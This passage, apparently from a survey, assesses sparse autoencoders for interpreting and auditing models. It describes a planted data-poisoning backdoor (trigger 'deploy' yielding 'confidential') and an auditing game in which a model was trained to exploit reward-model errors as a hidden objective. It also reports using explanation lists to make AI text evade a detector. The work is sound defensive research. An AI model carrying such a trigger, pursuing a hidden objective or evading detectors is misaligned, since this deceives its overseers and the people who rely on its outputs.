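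Neither percentage measures how much of the network's behaviour depends on the residual. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who replaced the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model with transcoders and traced how its predictions depended on the transcoders' entries. With a separate transcoder for each layer, 37% of the weighted influence from input to output passed only through entries. When entries could write to several later layers, the same number of them raised this share to 61%, leaving 39% that passed through at least one residual. Some of what a single-layer dictionary misses may therefore be spread across layers.

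A small part of the state can also have a large effect. In another study the survey covers, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found directions that affect how likely a model is to produce particular words. They used these to split the state's representation of a concept into two parts, one built from the best 16 directions and the other containing the rest. The first part contained only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. An SAE could explain 93% of the variance in such a representation and still leave out most of what affects the answer. The experiment used proprietary models, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

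Training the dictionary on a narrower range of text can shrink the residual. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical questions and answers. On this material, their SAEs explained about 15 to 20% more variance than public SAEs of the same size trained on general text. The residual was smaller and less linear, as expected if their dictionaries captured more of the ordinary medical features.

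The comparison favours the medical SAEs because they were trained on the kind of text used in the test, most of which came from exam questions in a uniform format. O'Neill and colleagues, who work for the company Parsed, conclude that such dictionaries can learn all the features a domain requires, which is a stronger claim than these results support. A narrow dictionary may also lack atoms for things that rarely appear in medical exams, such as the layout of hospital forms.

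Another approach is to train the network around a fixed dictionary. Inserting an SAE increases prediction loss, and Engels reports that this training reduced the increase by 30% to 55%. The network had evidently learned to rely less on what the dictionary left out, or to encode more of it in a form the dictionary could represent, but the lower loss doesn't show which. The ParityTransformer passes only the code to its MLP blocks, which removes the residual from their input but not from the paths that bypass the code.

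### When features combine

A sparse code sums its active atoms, and each one contributes the same vector whatever else is active. Suppose the state for "hot dog" contains the directions for "hot" and "dog" plus an extra vector that appears only when both are present. A dictionary can represent this by adding an atom for the extra vector or for the whole phrase. But a thousand features form 499,500 pairs, so the dictionary can do this only for the most common ones.

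Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, instead added a component that multiplies entries. If $v_i$ is a learned list of numbers for entry i, the component computes

$$\sum_{i<j} z_i z_j\,(v_i\odot v_j)$$

where ⊙ multiplies two lists position by position. Each term is zero unless both entries are active. A second component adds linear combinations of the entries. The title mentions joint training because Claflin trained the dictionary and these components together, but the language model, OpenLLaMA-3B, stayed frozen and there was no task.

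Joint training reduced the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162 and a measure of distortion in the model's output by 51.9%. The linear component alone reduced the distortion by 50.9%, and the multiplying component alone by 8.6%, so most of the reduction in distortion didn't require interactions. If the linear component receives the same entries as the dictionary, as the formulas imply, an ordinary SAE could match its gain by changing its atoms, since Dz + Lz = (D + L)z, and the baseline may have been a poorly fitted SAE.

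Claflin also changed one of the new interaction features and measured the effect on formal and emotional words. The effect depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence, because he selected the feature from 7,500 for its sensitivity to those properties. The experiments cover only one layer of one model. They suggest that products of entries can slightly improve a reconstruction, but not that the network stores information in this form.

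A network can also combine features without adding a vector to the layer that the dictionary describes. For example, later layers may respond to "hot" and "dog" together differently than to either alone. Under joint training, whether the code shows the combination should depend on the predictor. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two factors is present. A linear predictor can't compute this from one entry per factor, so the prediction loss pushes the encoder to create an entry for the combination, such as "both present". A reader can then see the combination, but not how the encoder detected it. A predictor with several layers can compute the label from the two separate entries, so the code may list both factors correctly without showing how they determine the label.

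## Can people use a sparse code to correct and audit a model?

An incomplete code is still useful if it helps someone find a fault or correct a prediction. Few studies directly test whether sparse codes help people do this. In experiments with simplified models, people learned to predict a model's output but didn't reliably notice its mistakes. Researchers have also used sparse codes to investigate working systems, but they usually did the auditing themselves, so we know less about how well outsiders would do.

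### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear regression. The study didn't use a learned dictionary, but it tests the idea behind sparse codes under very favourable conditions, because the model has only a few inputs and their meanings are clear, such as "number of bathrooms".

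The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the four groups with a model saw identical predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed among those four.

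After ten practice apartments, participants priced twelve more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

People who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at predicting its output. They didn't follow it significantly more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model less than people who couldn't.

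A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the details of the model had distracted people from the apartment itself, and the other two experiments fit that explanation. When participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients almost disappeared. In an unplanned analysis, the group that saw all eight coefficients did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices.

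A sparse code with forty active entries contains more detail than eight coefficients, and its descriptions are vaguer. On the other hand, these participants were members of the public paid $2.50 each, and a trained auditor might do better. The results at least suggest that auditors should form their own view of a case before reading the code.

### Sparse decision layers

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested people using real neural networks. An image classifier typically ends in a decision layer, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of features from the layer below. Their network, ResNet-50, has 2,048 such features. Wong and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained a new decision layer with an elastic-net penalty on its weights. Each ImageNet class then needed only 20 to 30 features.

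The sparsity is in the predictor's weights, as in the multi-task method of Lachapelle and colleagues, and here the features are ordinary neurons. The new layer was trained after the network, but it makes the predictions, so no prediction bypasses it.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions when the layer uses all its features, only the most heavily weighted ones (ten for ImageNet, five for film reviews), or only the others.

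| Task | Decision layer | All features | Top features only | Other features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Dense | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet photographs | Sparse | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| Film reviews | Dense | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 |
| Film reviews | Sparse | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |

On film reviews, the five largest weights of the sparse layer account for all of its accuracy, but someone who read the five largest weights of the dense layer would learn almost nothing about how that layer classifies.

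In the human study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five features that a decision layer used for an unnamed class, along with each feature's weight and pictures illustrating it. They then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks, they chose correctly 63.0% of the time (± 3.0) for the sparse layer and 35.6% (± 3.1) for the dense one. Random guessing would give 33.3%.

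The result shows that people can learn something useful about the model from the few features they have time to look at. It doesn't show that the sparse layer's features are individually clearer, because five features are a large share of the 20 to 30 in a sparse layer but a tiny share of 2,048. The workers also only predicted the model's choices, and the apartment experiments suggest that this skill doesn't carry over to spotting errors.

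Wong and colleagues then looked for errors themselves, in two language models that detect toxic comments. They already knew that one, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. Other researchers had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. Wong and colleagues gave both models sparse decision layers and made a word cloud for each feature from the words that activated it most strongly.

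In Debiased-BERT, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity. Instead, they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that counted against toxicity, so the correction had reversed the bias. To confirm this, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of comments that the model had correctly called toxic. In the three examples they print, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45, all below the 0.5 threshold for toxicity.

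All three comments started just above the threshold, so a small change was enough to reverse the classification. This still counts as an audit, because the researchers found a fault they hadn't expected and confirmed it by changing the input. They showed this only for Debiased-BERT with the new decision layer. The original dense layer weights the same features differently, so it would need its own test.

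### An AI-text detector

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built with sparse codes. Teachers and journals use detectors to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and someone accused of using AI has good reason to ask what the decision was based on.

Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a language model, Gemma-2-2B, to detect AI-written text.
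2. Train post hoc SAEs on its activations at four layers.
3. Have another language model, Gemini, describe each entry, and discard entries whose descriptions don't predict their activity well enough (a rank correlation below 0.7).
4. Train a sparse linear classifier on the largest value of each remaining entry in the document.

They also tested Gemma without fine-tuning, using public SAEs either unchanged or trained further on the detection texts. The table gives each detector's AUC in per cent, where guessing scores 50. The training data came from a collection called COLING. Both its test set and the separate RAID benchmark differ from the training texts.

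| Detector | Similar to training texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no SAE | 99.8 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Grammar and punctuation counts | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma with SAEs, readable entries | 99.2 | 82.4 | 92.0 |
| Ordinary Gemma with public SAEs, all entries | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Ordinary Gemma with public SAEs, readable entries | 95.2 | 88.2 | 93.0 |
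| Ordinary Gemma with further-trained SAEs, readable entries | 96.9 | 95.3 | 94.5 |

Discarding the unreadable entries reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The exception was the version with public SAEs, which lost six points on the COLING test set.

Sparse codes from ordinary Gemma did better on unfamiliar texts than the fine-tuned detector. The advantage may come from leaving Gemma's weights unchanged rather than from using sparse codes. The main comparison doesn't include a linear classifier on ordinary Gemma's activations, so it doesn't show that sparse codes are better than dense activations.

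The audit covered academic peer reviews. Every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on these reviews was almost perfect, so they suspected that the data contained an accidental giveaway and read the descriptions of the most influential entries. One entry responded to double colons after bold section headings and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Another responded to opening square brackets and was active in 22,541 reviews by Llama and seven by people. A third responded to a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop and was active in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI-written ones.

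The detector had therefore learned formatting habits as well as style. Whether this is a fault depends on how people will use the detector. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit is fair evidence if a language model shows it everywhere, but a journal that strips out formatting would need a detector that doesn't rely on it. The sparse code lets the developer choose between the two. The developer could probably have discovered the reliance on formatting without it, because the detector based on grammar and punctuation counts was also nearly perfect on these reviews, and its features have names from the start.

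### Are the detector's explanations correct?

The final classifier is linear, so removing an entry changes its score by exactly that entry's contribution. But the entry's description may not correctly identify what in the text caused that contribution. To test this, Dugan and colleagues gave Gemini the description of one active entry at a time and asked it to rewrite the document without that characteristic. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the change they expected from the entry's contribution.

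On peer reviews, the expected and actual effects agreed fairly well across entries, with rank correlations between 0.69 and 0.81. On the more varied COLING texts, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.62, and for about a fifth to two-fifths of the entries, rewriting moved the score in the opposite direction from what was expected. Some of these failures may come from Gemini's rewrites, which can change other things too. But a student who received such an explanation couldn't rely on it much.

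In a second test, Gemini had to make AI-written documents pass as human. A plain request succeeded for at most 8.7% of documents. When Gemini revised each document using the list of active entries, then did so twice more with updated lists, it succeeded for 60% to 100%, depending on the detector and the data. Dugan and colleagues think this suggests that the lists are fairly complete. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a rewrite only has to push the score past a threshold and can leave many cues in place. The result also means that publishing the explanations would help people evade the detector.

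Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions tend to be too broad. An entry might respond to "Tom" only after "Hello", but if "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the description "the word Tom" gets a perfect score. In an informal check, about half of the descriptions they tested matched the entries almost exactly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

Researchers have also built classifiers on SAE codes for other purposes, such as reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Dugan and colleagues object that these systems use every entry in the code, including those with no clear meaning, so an auditor could read an accurate description of every clear entry and still miss the reason for a score.

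### Correcting a driving model

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) used a sparse code to change the behaviour of GTRS, a driving model that scores many possible paths for the car and chooses the best. GTRS has separate outputs for aspects of driving such as progress, collisions and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard trained a post hoc SAE with 256 entries, 64 of them active at a time, on the state just before these outputs.

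An entry that responds to a car close ahead also influenced the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the model has learned a correlation, because cars often stop close together at lights. If so, the score might depend partly on what the car in front is doing. This is a plausible fault, but they didn't test it, for example by showing the model the same junction with and without the other car.

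To improve the driving, they chose three other entries. One, number 177, had a negative influence on several outputs, and the other two were closely correlated with it. Setting all three to zero raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original model without the SAE. The edited model drives more cautiously. It stayed on the drivable area more often (0.875, up from 0.746) and caused fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

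Motzkus and Bernhard corrected the model without auditing it. They don't say what the three entries represent, so we don't know what information the model lost or when it might need it. It also isn't clear that the entries were harmful. Inserting an ordinary TopK SAE with no entries removed gave scores from 0.418 to 0.552, depending on its size and sparsity, and one of these SAEs already beat the original model. Given that variation, the gain of 0.069 over the original model is hard to interpret without a comparison in which three randomly chosen entries are set to zero.

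### Faults that researchers planted

In an audit of a real system, nobody knows how many faults the auditor missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves. Mack and colleagues planted one to test whether they could use their ParityTransformer's codes to trace a behaviour back to the training documents that caused it.

They inserted the trigger word "deploy" together with the target word "confidential" at 1,024 places in a training corpus and fine-tuned a small ParityTransformer on it. The model then produced the target on all 128 test inputs with the trigger and on about 5% of inputs without it. Next, they mixed 100 of the poisoned documents with 12,800 clean ones. For each of 120 new texts containing the trigger, they ranked the documents by how similar their codes were to the text's code. A random list of 100 documents would contain 0.8 poisoned ones on average.

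Lists for texts with the trigger contained more poisoned documents than lists for ordinary texts. But precision, the share of retrieved documents that were poisoned, was still low. The ParityTransformer's codes, which developed together with the model, did about as well as codes from post hoc SAEs, and did best in later layers. They also take less work to use because they come with the model, while the post hoc approach needed a separate SAE for each of the 12 layers.

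This was an easier problem than an auditor would face. Mack and colleagues knew the trigger and put it in every query, and they tuned the retrieval settings on data where they knew which documents were poisoned. Poisoned examples also made up an eighth of each batch used to train the SAEs. Someone who already knew both words could find the documents with a text search. The experiment shows that the codes retain some trace of the poisoned documents, but not that anyone could use the codes to discover the poisoning.

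A better test of discovery is the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The organisers taught a language model about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of them. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

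Teams found the answer using several tools, including a post hoc SAE, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to expose the fault. This is some of the best evidence that a sparse code can help people find a fault they weren't told about. However, we can't tell from the game how much the SAE added, because the successful teams had other powerful tools and the fourth team had neither the SAE nor the training data. A fairer test would give several teams the same data and only some of them the SAE.

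### Known and unknown concepts

If an auditor already knows what to look for, simpler methods usually work at least as well as an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found this on their 113 classification tasks. Peng and colleagues describe a second large comparison, by Wu and colleagues (2025), on 500 concepts. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression on dense activations and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than an SAE. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the SAE at steering a model towards a concept. After these results, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

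Peng and colleagues reply with their distinction between known and unknown concepts. The researcher chose the concept beforehand in all these tests, whereas an auditor often has to find out which of thousands of possible concepts affects an outcome. Dense activations can predict the outcome, but they don't give the auditor a list of candidate concepts. Peng and colleagues cite work led by their co-author Movva that used SAE entries to generate hypotheses about what makes people click on news headlines. One candidate was whether the headline mentions surprise or shock.

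The distinction is useful, and it fits the peer-review case, where nobody had thought of double colons. But SAEs' successes at discovery need to be compared with those of other methods. For example, a language model could read a sample of human and AI-written reviews and suggest differences directly. If the SAE finds important faults that such methods miss, that would be a strong argument for it.

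An auditor can use the sparse code to find a candidate concept, such as a hospital's lettering on X-rays. Once the auditor has named the candidate, they can collect examples with and without it and train an ordinary probe, or edit the images. A mediocre detector is then good enough for the search, provided that the auditor checks the result with a better one.

### Searching thousands of entries

An auditor who searches many entries will find false leads by chance. Suppose the auditor tests 32,768 entries for an association with a label, and none of them is really associated. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 1,638 entries will pass. Requiring a p-value below 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015, keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5%, but it also rejects many weak but real associations.

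As a compromise, an auditor can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false leads among the selected entries. With a limit of 10%, an auditor who selects 100 entries should expect about ten or fewer to be false, which is acceptable if each entry will be tested further.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applies a method called knockoffs to SAE entries. It creates a fake copy of each entry that has the same correlations with the other entries as the original does, but no information about the label beyond what the original entries contain. A classifier then learns from the real and fake entries together, and each entry j gets the score

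$$W_j=|w_j|-|\tilde w_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the classifier's weight on the real entry and $\tilde w_j$ its weight on the copy. If a real entry adds nothing to what the other entries say about the label, it and its copy are interchangeable, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are false. The method selects every entry with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

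$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

and q is the false discovery rate that the auditor will accept.

Enkhbayar tested this on an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 entries, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 most active entries. The formula implies that at most 11 entries had equally large negative scores, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

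Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% of the tested entries are noise. This doesn't follow, because the method limits false selections but doesn't measure how many real associations it misses. An entry can also go unselected because a similar entry already supplies the same information.

The 10% guarantee is only approximate here. Enkhbayar generates the copies as if the entries followed a Gaussian distribution. But an entry that is active in 5% of sentences is exactly zero in the other 95%, while a Gaussian copy is almost never exactly zero. So the real entry and its copy are not fully interchangeable, even if neither is related to the label.

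Two choices would matter more in an audit. Testing only the 512 most active entries leaves out 98% of the dictionary, probably including any entry for a rare fault. The labels came from the reviews, so the selected entries predict whether a review is positive, but the language model may not use that information. An auditor should instead test for associations with the model's own outputs or errors. A simpler safeguard is to search for candidates in one half of the data and test only those few in the other half. The driving study would be more convincing if it had reported such a split.

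### What an audit needs

To audit a model, people need readable entries whose descriptions hold for the inputs on which the model goes wrong. These inputs are often unusual, so a high average score for the descriptions isn't enough. For example, "the word Tom" is a safe description only if the detector is used on texts where Tom follows "Hello".

An audit also needs complete coverage, meaning that everything the prediction depends on passes through an entry that someone examines. In Wong's decision layer and Dugan's final classifier, everything does pass through the entries, because they are the only inputs. This isn't true of a post hoc SAE beside a running network, since the network also uses the residual that the SAE leaves unexplained. Whether someone examines the relevant entries depends on the auditor's effort. If a fault is spread over forty entries, the auditor has to test groups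 of entries as well as single ones. The most direct way to measure how much auditors miss is to plant faults of different kinds and count how many they find.

Finally, an audit needs a causal check, and there are two things to change. Changing the entry tests whether the output depends on it. Changing the input, as Wong and colleagues did with "christianity", tests whether the output depends on the thing the entry is named after. The combination of results is more informative than either alone:

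| Changing the entry affects the output | Changing the named thing in the input affects the output | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the named thing, at least partly through this entry |
| Yes | No | The name is wrong, or the entry also carries other information (leakage) |
| No | Yes | The model uses the named thing through other entries or outside the code |
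| No | No | The model doesn't depend on it for these inputs |

In the X-ray example, suppose zeroing the entry for "fluid at the base of the lung" changes the diagnosis, but digitally removing the fluid from the film doesn't. The auditor would know that the entry depends on something else, and could look for it by blanking out other parts of the film, including the corner with the hospital's lettering.
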